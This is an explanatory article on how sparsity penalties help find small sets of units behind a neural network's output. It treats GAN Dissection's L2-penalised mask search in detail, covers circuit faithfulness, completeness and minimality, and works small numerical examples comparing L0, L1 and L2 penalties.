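# Sparsity Penalties for Finding the Few Units Behind a Generative Model's Output

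## The problem of finding the few units behind an output

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples and produces new material of the same kind, such as pictures or text. It has thousands or millions of small internal parts between its input and output. To explain why something appeared in the output, such as a tree in a picture or a plural verb in a sentence, researchers usually look for a short list of parts that accounts for it. Sparsity penalties are one way to get such a list. They worsen a solution's score when it includes many parts, so the optimisation procedure settles on few. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied such a penalty to image generators, and researchers now use successors to that penalty on language models.

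### Models, layers and units

The image generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN's generator takes a list of random numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last produces a picture. A second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, supplies the training signal. A middle layer outputs a stack of small grids of numbers, called feature maps. Each grid is one channel, and Bau and colleagues treat each channel as a unit. A typical middle layer in their generators has 512 channels.

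A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Both blocks add their results to a running sum that goes on to the next layer. The attention block consists of several attention heads, and the MLP block consists of many neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose internals researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Pythia-1b, an open research model, has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or about 131,000 in all.

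A unit is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch on or off individually: a feature-map channel, a neuron, an attention head, or a learned feature. Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns. A unit's activation is its output for a given input.

### Correlation and ablation

The easiest way to connect a unit with an object is to check whether they appear together. Bau and colleagues enlarged each unit's feature map to the image's size, kept the region above a threshold, and compared it with the output of a segmentation program that labels every pixel. Their score was the area of overlap divided by the combined area. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, across different colours, materials and viewpoints. In the same layer, 31 of the 512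 units matched tables or parts of tables.

Those 31 units may not produce the tables. A unit may respond to something that usually accompanies a table, or carry information that later layers never use, and several units may duplicate one another. Work on text faced the same problem. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that researchers first relied on probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and that causal tests have since become central to the field. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the output depends on it.

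The basic causal test is ablation. The experimenter replaces a unit's activation with an uninformative value, commonly zero or the unit's average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the network as usual and observes what changes. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues set tree-related units to zero. As they zeroed more of these units, the trees shrank but the buildings stayed. Forcing the same units on at a chosen spot made trees appear there. The choice of units matters much more than the number ablated. In another generator, people identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. Ablating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17.

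A language model, for example, should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both phrases, so it can't determine the verb. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that the log probability of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48 on average, or odds of roughly 32 to 1. Setting 18 neurons and a single attention head to their average activations cut this gap by 78%, to 0.76, or odds of about 2 to 1. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's grammatical number forward, and the other eight neurons act where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues do not regard this as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

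### Why nobody can try every set

With ablation in hand, the obvious plan is to test every set of units and keep the best. The number of ways to choose 20 units from 512 is

512! / (20! × 492!) ≈ 4 × 10³⁵.

Testing every set of 20 units out of 512 would take about a billion times the age of the universe at a billion tests a second, and it assumes that the right size is already known to be 20. If the size is unknown, there are 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A circuit is a subset of a model's units or connections that carries out one behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) names the number of candidates as the main obstacle to finding circuits, because any subnetwork could be the right one.

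Testing units one at a time needs only 512 tests, but it can mislead when units work together or can replace each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A few heads copy the right name to the output. Ablating all of these heads at once reduced measured performance by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A single-unit test would find little effect from these backup heads, since they do most of their copying only when the main heads are ablated. Deleting units one after another, and leaving out each unit whose removal does no harm, can miss them for the same reason.

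*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for multilayer perceptrons, deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard when the network's depth is limited, and the standard kinds of efficient approximation are ruled out too. These results concern the worst case. Trained networks could in principle have structure that makes the problem easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

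### A mask in place of a search

The usual remedy is to stop treating selection as a yes-or-no matter. Each unit u gets a weight α_u between 0 and 1, and the list of all these weights is the mask. In this section 1 means that the unit is kept and 0 that it is ablated. (*GAN Dissection* has it the other way round, with 1 for a unit under full intervention.) If r_u is the unit's own activation and b_u the uninformative value, the network runs on

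α_u · r_u + (1 − α_u) · b_u.

A weight of 0.5 therefore puts the unit halfway between working and ablated. Since the output now changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust them. A backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every weight, and each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step needs one backward pass, whether the layer has 50 units or 5,000.

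Left to itself this procedure has no reason to drop anything, because a mask of all ones reproduces the model perfectly. Hence the penalty. The general objective is to choose the mask α that minimises

L(α) + λ · S(α),

where L(α) is the loss on the behaviour, meaning how badly the masked model reproduces what the full model does, S(α) is the size of the mask, and λ is the penalty weight that sets the exchange rate between them. Suppose S simply counts the units kept and λ is 0.01. In the best mask, every unit that stays must then lower the loss by at least 0.01, or dropping it would improve the total. Raising λ makes units harder to justify, until the cheapest mask is the empty one. Other measures of size, such as the sum of the weights or the square root of the sum of their squares, lead to different masks.

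The complexity result still applies when a mask is used. Gradient descent ends at a mask that small changes do not improve, but a smaller or better one may exist. It may also leave many weights at intermediate values, and a mask with 400 units at 0.3 still has to be reduced to a short list.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a set of units, however it was found, and most later work has kept them in some form. A set is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, complete if it contains every unit the model uses to produce the behaviour, and minimal if no unit can be removed without loss.

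For faithfulness, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a formula that is now common:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average score on the behaviour, for instance the gap between the right and the wrong verb. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the chosen set ablated, and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. Subtracting m(∅) matters because a model with all its units at their averages may still lean towards the right answer, and the set should get no credit for that. Say the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the set on its own 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the set accounts for 80% of the behaviour. The ideal is 1, not the highest number possible. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the correct name, and a set that leaves such heads out can score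 above the full model, which is also a failure to reproduce it. (Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the baseline: their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's score of 3.56.)

The test for completeness does the opposite, removing the chosen set and keeping everything else. Marks and colleagues substitute the resulting score for m(C) in the same formula, so the ideal becomes 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also tests a circuit by removing it. Wang and colleagues' example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task, shows why faithfulness is not enough. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but the other can still do the task when the first is removed, so an explanation that names only one misses half of the mechanism.

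Wang and colleagues also wanted the circuit and the full model to score alike after both had lost the same subset of the circuit, whichever subset that was. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. They found only small discrepancies when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same role. But a search that deliberately built up bad cases found a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit kept 87% of the behaviour on its own but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, failed this hardest test of completeness. Redundancy is a large part of the problem. *Interpretability in the Wild*, as restated in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), in effect counts a unit as relevant if changing it alters the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. That definition includes the backup heads, but checking it takes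 a great deal of computation.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four grades of minimality. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the repeated terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

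| Grade | What it requires | A set that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is indispensable | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | No single member can go | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No group of members can go | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful set exists anywhere | Node 1 |

The set of nodes 1, 2 and 3 passes the usual test, because removing any one of them breaks the output. But nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other, so both can be removed together. In the set of nodes 2 and 4, neither node can be removed, alone or together, but the set is twice as large as necessary and doesn't include node 1, which is sufficient by itself. Checking units one at a time until each is indispensable therefore guarantees only local minimality, meaning that no single remaining unit can be removed.

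### What small sets are good for

Hadad and colleagues call it a common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. A person can read through a few dozen units but not 131,000. A short list also makes it possible to edit the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier of professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier largely learned gender. A person then reviewed the features in its circuit and ablated those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

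Small sets of units also yield testable predictions. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that works by detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit.

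A short list of units is not in itself evidence of a good explanation. Any procedure can return one if λ is high enough, and an empty list explains nothing. For a case study of verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a strict threshold so that they could label every unit by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Arora and colleagues, working with different units in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, needed about 200 neurons for verb agreement and came close to ideal scores on both faithfulness and completeness.

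## How GAN Dissection used an L2 penalty to find object units

Bau and colleagues wanted to know which units make an image generator draw a particular kind of object. They describe the generator as two functions in sequence. The first, h, turns the random input z into the activations r of one middle layer. The second, f, turns those activations into the picture x:

r = h(z) and x = f(r).

Because f receives only r, the activations must already determine whether the picture will contain a tree. The open question was whether each of the 512 units carries a little of that information or a few carry most of it. Bau and colleagues looked for a small set of units that carry most of it, in two phases. First they measured how closely each unit matches each kind of object. Then they forced units off and on, and used an L2 penalty in searching for the set with the largest effect on the object.

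The generators were Progressive GANs, which begin training on small images and move on to larger ones. They were trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs of churches, bedrooms, kitchens and other scenes. The main interventions act on layer4. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same kind of generator, reports that this layer has 512 units, each with a feature map of 8 × 8 locations. The output image is 256 × 256 pixels, so each location corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square.

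### Matching units with objects

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual name for the score that compares a unit's active region with an object. It depends on where the active region ends, so each unit needs a threshold. For unit u and object class c, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold t that maximises

I(r_u > t ; s_c) / H(r_u > t , s_c).

Here s_c marks the pixels that the segmentation program assigns to class c. The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is above t reveals about whether the pixel belongs to the object. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty in the two together. The ratio is highest at the threshold where the unit is most informative about the object. GAN Dissection sets the thresholds on separate validation data, so the final scores don't benefit from the tuning.

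The segmentation program can label 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, to find units that specialise in one part. When they compared generators, they counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75. The IoU threshold is generous, since 0.05 means that the overlap is only a twentieth of the combined area. The best units score far higher, such as one in a living-room generator that matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In that unit's layer, 65 of the 512 units match sofas to some degree.

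Units that match objects are concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first layer has almost none, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many. From layer 10 onwards, the units match materials, edges and colours instead.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues paid people to describe what the units of one living-room layer respond to, with five to nine people per unit. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The program gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters in a second round accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. For one of the other five, people who saw the 20 images that activated the unit most called it a sofa unit, but the program found that over 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings. Some units also respond to things the program has no label for, such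 as the white bars of a letterboxed photograph.

The program mislabeled parts of unrealistic pictures from an older bedroom generator as sky, ground and buildings, so Bau and colleagues had to filter out the units responsible. The 2020 paper reports a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts for the same kind of program. The program also measures the outcome of every intervention below, so a reported drop in trees is a drop in the pixels it labels as trees.

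### Forcing units off and on

To test whether matching units also help to draw the object, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units to fixed values at chosen locations and ran the rest of the generator as usual. For a set of units U and a set of locations P, they produced two altered pictures:

- x_a, with the units in U set to zero at P (ablation);
- x_i, with the units in U set to a constant k at P (insertion).

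Turning a unit off means setting it to zero, and turning it on means setting it to its value in a constant k, which has one number per unit and differs between object classes. For doors, each unit's number is its average activation at locations where a door appears, with more weight on locations that the door covers more fully. Setting all 512 units to k at one location tends to produce a door there. The next step is to find which of the 512 units matter.

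The two pictures give the average causal effect of U on class c:

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

E is the average over random inputs and locations, so δ is how much of the object appears when the units are on minus how much appears when they are off. Bau and colleagues divide δ by the object's usual frequency, E[s_c(x)], so that rare and common objects are comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the sampled area, and a set of units raises this to 50% when on and lowers it to 5% when off. The raw effect is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the normalised effect is 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25.

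The measure combines the gain from inserting a set of units, relative to the untouched picture, with the loss from ablating the set. A set that adds doors easily can therefore score well even if it contributes little to the doors the generator already draws, and the reverse is also possible. The results for removal and insertion therefore need separate attention.

### Partial interventions and the penalty

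Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several units together. To search for such sets, they gave every unit a degree of intervention α_u between 0 and 1, where 1 means full intervention and 0 means that the unit runs as usual. At the chosen locations the activations become

(1 − α_u) · r_u for ablation, and

α_u · k_u + (1 − α_u) · r_u for insertion.

A unit with activation 4, k of 10 and α of 0.25 drops to 3 in the first picture and rises to 5.5 in the second. If every α is 0, the two pictures are identical, so δ is zero.

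The search then minimises

−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂,

where ‖α‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second charges for intervention. Bau and colleagues give one reason for the second term, which is that they "seek a minimal set" of causal units. The norm's pull on a weight fades as the weight approaches zero, so it makes weights small without by itself making them exactly zero.

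Computing the slope of this loss requires working backwards through the segmentation program and the later layers of the generator. This is possible because the segmentation program is a neural network that outputs graded scores. The search changes only the 512 numbers in α and leaves both networks fixed.

In a church scene, most places in the sky, on grass or in trees will never show a door, so a random location is usually uninformative for training. To focus on places where the object is possible, Bau and colleagues drew half of the training locations from places where it is present, and half from places where it is absent but would appear if all units were set to k. For evaluation, they used unselected samples, ablating units over the whole image and inserting them at uniformly sampled locations.

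GAN Dissection also used the matching phase to set the search's starting values. Each α_u starts at the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best-matching unit starts at 1 and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5. Gradient descent finds only a nearby low point of the loss, so the starting values can influence which units rank highest, particularly where several units could have the same effect.

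Finally, GAN Dissection clamped every α_u to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. The clamp can make a weight exactly zero, which the L2 term can't do. If intervening on a unit works against the object, the gradient pushes its weight below zero and the clamp holds it at zero. Units that help a little aren't pushed below zero in this way, so their weights can stay positive.

### What the released code does

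The GAN Dissection repository, CSAILVision/gandissect, dates from November 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. A third party has posted a copy of the optimisation script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The copy gives more detail than the published description and differs from it in two ways, though it may not match the original script.

| Part of the search | Paper | Copy of the script |
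|---|---|---|
| Penalty | λ times the L2 norm | λ times the sum of squares |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 |
| Penalty weight λ | A free setting | 0.005 by default |
| Range of α | Clamped to [0, 1] at each step | The same |
| Units kept for evaluation | 20 | Mainly 20, with one test at 10 |

The second departure is minor, since Adam is a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, but the first matters more. With λ at 0.005, the penalty for full intervention on 20 units is 0.005 × √20 ≈ 0.022 under the norm and 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 under the sum of squares. For all 512 units, the penalties are about 0.11 and 2.56. If the segmentation score runs from 0 to 1, the effect in the script for one pair of locations can improve by at most 2, when the object vanishes completely at one location and appears completely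 at the other. Under the sum of squares, the penalty for full intervention on every unit therefore always exceeds the improvement, whereas under the plain norm such an intervention could easily be worthwhile. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper's formula with the script's λ will get a much weaker penalty.

The script first generates 10,000 pictures and picks the 1,200 in which the object fills some location most fully. It uses 1,000 of these for training and 200 for evaluation. For insertion, it generates another 10,000 pictures, tries five locations in each with all units set to k, and keeps the 1,200 pictures where the object increases most at a place that didn't already contain it. Training makes 10 passes over the 1,000 training pairs and updates α after every 20 pairs, for 500 updates in all. This takes little computation compared with training a generator.

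One line in this copy of the script looks like a mistake. To measure an insertion, the script forces the units on at a location in one picture but reads the result at the location for the paired ablation picture. The two locations only sometimes match. If the original script has the same line, the insertion half of the objective gave a weaker and noisier signal than the formula implies, and the learned weights depended more on ablation.

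### Why the sets have 20 units

When the search ends, α is still a list of 512 numbers, many of them between 0 and 1. To get a set of units, Bau and colleagues kept the n largest components and set the rest to zero. They used n = 20 throughout to compare different classes and generators on an equal basis. Every set therefore has 20 units, whether it is for people, chairs or windows, and regardless of the scene type, the network or λ.

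What the penalised search supplies is the order of the units. Even there, the role of λ is smaller than it seems. Imagine that each unit adds to the causal effect independently, at a rate g_u per unit of α. Under the script's sum of squares, the best weight is then

α_u = g_u / (2λ),

with a ceiling of 1. At λ = 0.005, a unit with g_u = 0.004 ends at 0.4 and one with g_u = 0.002 at 0.2. Doubling λ halves both weights and leaves their order unchanged, so the same 20 units come out on top. The penalty weight matters for the order chiefly when more than 20 units reach the ceiling and tie, or when units interact. Real units do interact, so λ probably had some influence on which 20 units Bau and colleagues found, but it could not make the set larger or smaller.

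The cut-off is fixed at 20 units, however many an object depends on. If one object depends on 8 units and another on 60, the first list includes 12 units that barely matter and the second omits 40 that matter. The penalty is meant to produce a minimal set, but the procedure doesn't test whether any of the 20 units could be removed, so the set may not be even locally minimal.

### Causal ranking against simple matching

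Bau and colleagues tested whether the penalised search found better units than IoU scores did for trees in the church generator. They ablated increasingly large sets of units, chosen either by learned α or by IoU alone, and plotted the effect of each. Each set was the same for every picture.

Bau and colleagues present ranking units by α as a way to get a stronger effect than ranking by IoU, but they don't quantify the difference in the text, and they compare the rankings for only one class in one generator. The comparison also can't isolate the penalty's contribution, because the rankings differ both in their objective (causal effect or overlap) and in whether they include an L2 term. Isolating it would require a third curve, with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged. The script on Hugging Face has a setting for λ and labels runs with a non-default value separately, so this test would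 be easy to run, but the paper doesn't report one.

### What 20 units could remove

The removal experiments cover more objects. Bau and colleagues found sets of 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs in a generator of conference rooms, and ablated each set in turn. They measured the share of the object's pixels that vanished over 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

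The same object can be easy to remove from one type of scene and hard to remove from another. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in each of five generators trained on different scenes. This removed windows cleanly from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room tables and chairs. In some scenes the windows became smaller or fewer, and in others similar objects, such as paintings, replaced them.

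Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how much the generator has learned to vary whether an object appears. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, whereas curtains are optional. Modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, so nearly every bedroom in the training photographs would have one.

The chairs may also survive simply because of the cut-off at 20 units. If chairs in the conference-room generator occupy as many units as sofas do in the living-room generator, then ablating 20 leaves many of them active, and chairs should still appear. Both explanations could be true, because a generator may well devote more units to an object that it must always draw. The remaining chairs would reflect something about the scene under the first explanation, but would show that the list of 20 was too short under the second. Ablating 40 or 80 chair units and checking whether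 the chairs disappear would help to separate the two.

Ablating 20 units behind visible flaws lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, but people picked those units by eye rather than with this search. They looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most, which took about ten minutes for 512 units. In a separate test, human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were ablated. Bau and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which used no mask or penalty and scored each unit separately by how unrealistic its 10,000 most activating pictures were. Of the 20 worst units by that score, 10 were on the human list.

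### Doors in buildings but not in the sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues set the church generator's 20 door units to their door values at a single location. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall, even though the intervention was identical each time. Insertion worked best in plausible places, such as on bricks or an existing window. In some pictures, the extra door pixels came from enlarging a door already there.

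The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues followed its effect through the later layers by measuring how far each feature map changed relative to its usual size. A small change at layer4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer12. The change had a larger effect on the final layers when the location was on a building than when it was near trees or sky. So later layers can cancel a door introduced at layer4. Bau and colleagues left open how these layers do it.

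This limits what a list of door units can explain. The 20 units can trigger a door where the surroundings permit one, but other activations determine whether they do. The search had little chance of finding those, because a penalty on α can't recover a unit whose influence the experiment never measures. The interventions change activations only at the chosen location, not the neighbouring ones that represent the wall or the sky. The training locations for insertion are also ones where a door is known to be possible.

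The same sets of units power GANpaint, a demonstration that lets users paint objects, instead of colours, onto a generated picture. Bau and colleagues explain on their project page that each button, such as "door" or "brick", stands for 20 units. A brush stroke switches those units on or off where it touches the picture, and the generator fills in the details. If a user tries to paint a door in the sky, usually no door appears.

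### The generator experiments of 2020

The 2020 paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, extends the work to an image classifier and repeats the generator experiments with simpler methods. In the main text, Bau and colleagues rank units by IoU alone and take the top 20, instead of searching for an α. They count a unit as active wherever it exceeds its own top 1% level, whatever the class. To insert an object, they raise each chosen unit to that same level, whereas the earlier paper used the average for the class.

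With this plain ranking, removing the 20 most tree-specific units of layer4 from the church generator cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random pictures. The pictures still looked about as realistic, and the buildings stayed. Where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the generator now drew the wall and its windows. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than the final picture shows.

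Nearly half of the tree pixels remain when the 20 units that match trees best are removed, so this set falls well short of complete by the removal test. Some of the remaining trees may come from other units in the same layer that carry weaker tree signals. The penalised search might have picked a better 20, since it looks for causal effect directly, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

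Inserting doors gave much the same results as in 2018. Bau and colleagues forced the 20 door units on at every location of the feature map in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. This pattern appeared even though the units were chosen by IoU and the "on" value was different, which suggests that it comes from the generator and doesn't depend on how the units are chosen.

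GAN Dissection also examines a kitchen generator, where layer5 has the widest range of matching units. Of its 512 units, 67 match a concept with an IoU above 4%: 19 match whole objects, 41 match parts of objects, six match colours and one matches a material. Some concepts, such as ovens and chairs, match many units each.

One of these units, number 314, responds to parts of windows. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to predict whether a picture would contain a large window, one covering more than 5% of the image. A simple threshold was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But many kitchens had large windows even though unit 314 was inactive, so Bau and colleagues conclude that other units may also be able to draw windows.

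## What L2, L1 and L0 penalties do to a set of units

GAN Dissection needed its cut-off at 20 units because an L2 penalty makes weights smaller but leaves nearly all of them above zero. L1 and L0 penalties can set weights to exactly zero, so they can select a set of units without a cut-off. An example with four units shows why the penalties differ.

### Three measures of a mask

For a mask a = (a₁, …, a_n), the three measures are:

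- L0, written ‖a‖₀, the number of entries that are not zero;
- L1, written ‖a‖₁, the sum of the absolute values;
- L2, written ‖a‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squares.

Many programs, including the copy of the GAN Dissection script, use the squared L2 norm, which leaves out the square root.

Suppose two masks have the same total weight. The first has 10 units at 1, the second has 100 units at 0.1, and all other units are at 0. Both masks have an L1 norm of 10. Their L0 counts are 10 and 100, so an L0 penalty favours the first mask. Their squared L2 norms are 10 and 1, so a squared L2 penalty favours the second. L2 is therefore poorly suited to finding a minimal set, because the penalty is lower when a given total is spread over more units.

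### Four units with linear effects

Suppose that full intervention on each of four units adds these amounts of an object to the picture:

g = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02).

Suppose also that the effects simply add up. As in GAN Dissection, a_i = 1 means full intervention on unit i, and a_i = 0 means that the unit runs as usual. The search minimises

−g·a + penalty, with every a_i between 0 and 1,

where g·a = 0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.1a₃ + 0.02a₄. Without a penalty the answer is (1, 1, 1, 1), since every unit helps at least a little.

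**Squared L2.** With the penalty λ(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²), the slope of the loss for unit i is −g_i + 2λa_i, which is zero at a_i = g_i / (2λ). For λ = 0.4, this means dividing each effect by 0.8, which gives (0.625, 0.375, 0.125, 0.025). All four units stay in the mask, and no finite λ would bring any of them to zero. For example, dropping unit 4 from a weight of 0.01 would remove a penalty of 0.4 × 0.01² = 0.00004 but lose an effect of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the loss is always lower with a small weight on the unit than with none.

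**Unsquared L2.** With the penalty λ‖a‖₂, the slope for unit i is −g_i + λa_i / ‖a‖₂. The charge for each unit now depends on the size of the whole mask. Write N for ‖a‖₂. A weight below the ceiling of 1 then satisfies a_i = g_i N / λ. For λ = 0.4, units 1 and 2 would go above 1, so they stop there. The other two are at 0.25N and 0.05N, and N has to satisfy

N² = 1 + 1 + (0.25N)² + (0.05N)² = 2 + 0.065N².

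This gives N ≈ 1.46, and the mask is about (1, 1, 0.37, 0.07). Unit 1 now reaches full intervention, whereas the squared penalty with the same λ held it at 0.625.

The unsquared norm can produce zeros only by removing all four units at once. If all weights grow in proportion to g, the effect grows by ‖g‖₂ ≈ 0.592 per unit of N, while the penalty grows by λ. The best mask is therefore all zeros when λ is above about 0.592, and about (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.04) when λ is just below that.

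**L1.** Since the weights can't be negative, the penalty is λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) and the slope for unit i is −g_i + λ. This slope doesn't depend on a_i, so the weight rises to 1 if g_i is larger than λ and falls to 0 if g_i is smaller. With λ = 0.2, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0).

The **L0** penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit with a non-zero weight, whatever the weight. Since a larger weight adds no further penalty, the best weight is either 0 or 1. Full intervention changes the loss by −g_i + λ, so it lowers the loss only if g_i exceeds λ. With λ = 0.2, the mask is again (1, 1, 0, 0).

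| Penalty | λ | Best mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Squared L2 | 0.4 | (0.625, 0.375, 0.125, 0.025) |
| Unsquared L2 | 0.4 | (1, 1, 0.37, 0.07) |
| L1 | 0.2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| L0 | 0.2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

L2 therefore shrinks the weights and ranks the units, but it selects units only if a cut-off follows. Keeping the units above 0.25 in the squared L2 mask gives units 1 and 2, the same set as under L1. A squared L2 penalty followed by a cut-off at t selects the units with g_i > 2λt. Here that threshold is 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2, and doubling λ while halving t gives the same set. L2 can also fail to rank the top units. In the unsquared L2 mask, units 1 and 2 tie at 1 although their effects differ by 0.2.

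L1 and L0 give the same result here only because the effects are linear, which makes it best to use each unit fully or not at all. Even here, L1 is easier to optimise because its slope gives gradient descent a direction in which to move each weight. The L0 penalty is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it would contribute nothing to the gradient at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a search starting there would raise every weight to 1. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solved this problem for pruning networks by making the weights random during training, so that the expected number of nonzero weights has a usable slope.

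### Fitting a target

In many uses the weights have to match something, and a weight can be too large as well as too small. The simplest case is a squared-error fit. Keep the same four numbers, but let g_i now be the weight that fits the data best for unit i, and minimise

½ Σ (a_i − g_i)² + penalty.

A linear regression on uncorrelated, equally scaled units reduces to this. The weights are now regression coefficients rather than degrees of intervention, and they can be negative, though none are in this example.

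With a squared L2 penalty, the slope is a_i − g_i + 2λa_i, which is zero when a_i = g_i / (1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.4, every weight is divided by 1.8, which gives about (0.28, 0.17, 0.06, 0.01). Again, no weight reaches zero. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

Under L1, the slope for a positive weight is a_i − g_i + λ, which is zero at a_i = g_i − λ. If g_i is below λ, the slope is upward even at zero and the weight stays there. So

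a_i = max(g_i − λ, 0),

a rule known as soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2 the weights are (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). L1 selects the same two units as before but also takes 0.2 off each of them. This loss of size among the survivors is called shrinkage, and it also affects sparse autoencoders trained with L1. It distorts comparisons as well. The best-fitting weights of units 1 and 2 are in the ratio 5 to 3, but their L1 weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the second unit looks much less important than it is.

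Under L0, a unit that stays takes its best value g_i, because the penalty doesn't depend on the size of a nonzero weight. Dropping the unit adds ½g_i² to the error, so it stays if ½g_i² > λ, or g_i > √(2λ). A λ of 0.02 puts this threshold at 0.2 and gives (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), with both remaining weights at their best values. The λ of 0.2 from the linear example would put the threshold at 0.63 and remove all four units. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only for a particular loss and penalty.

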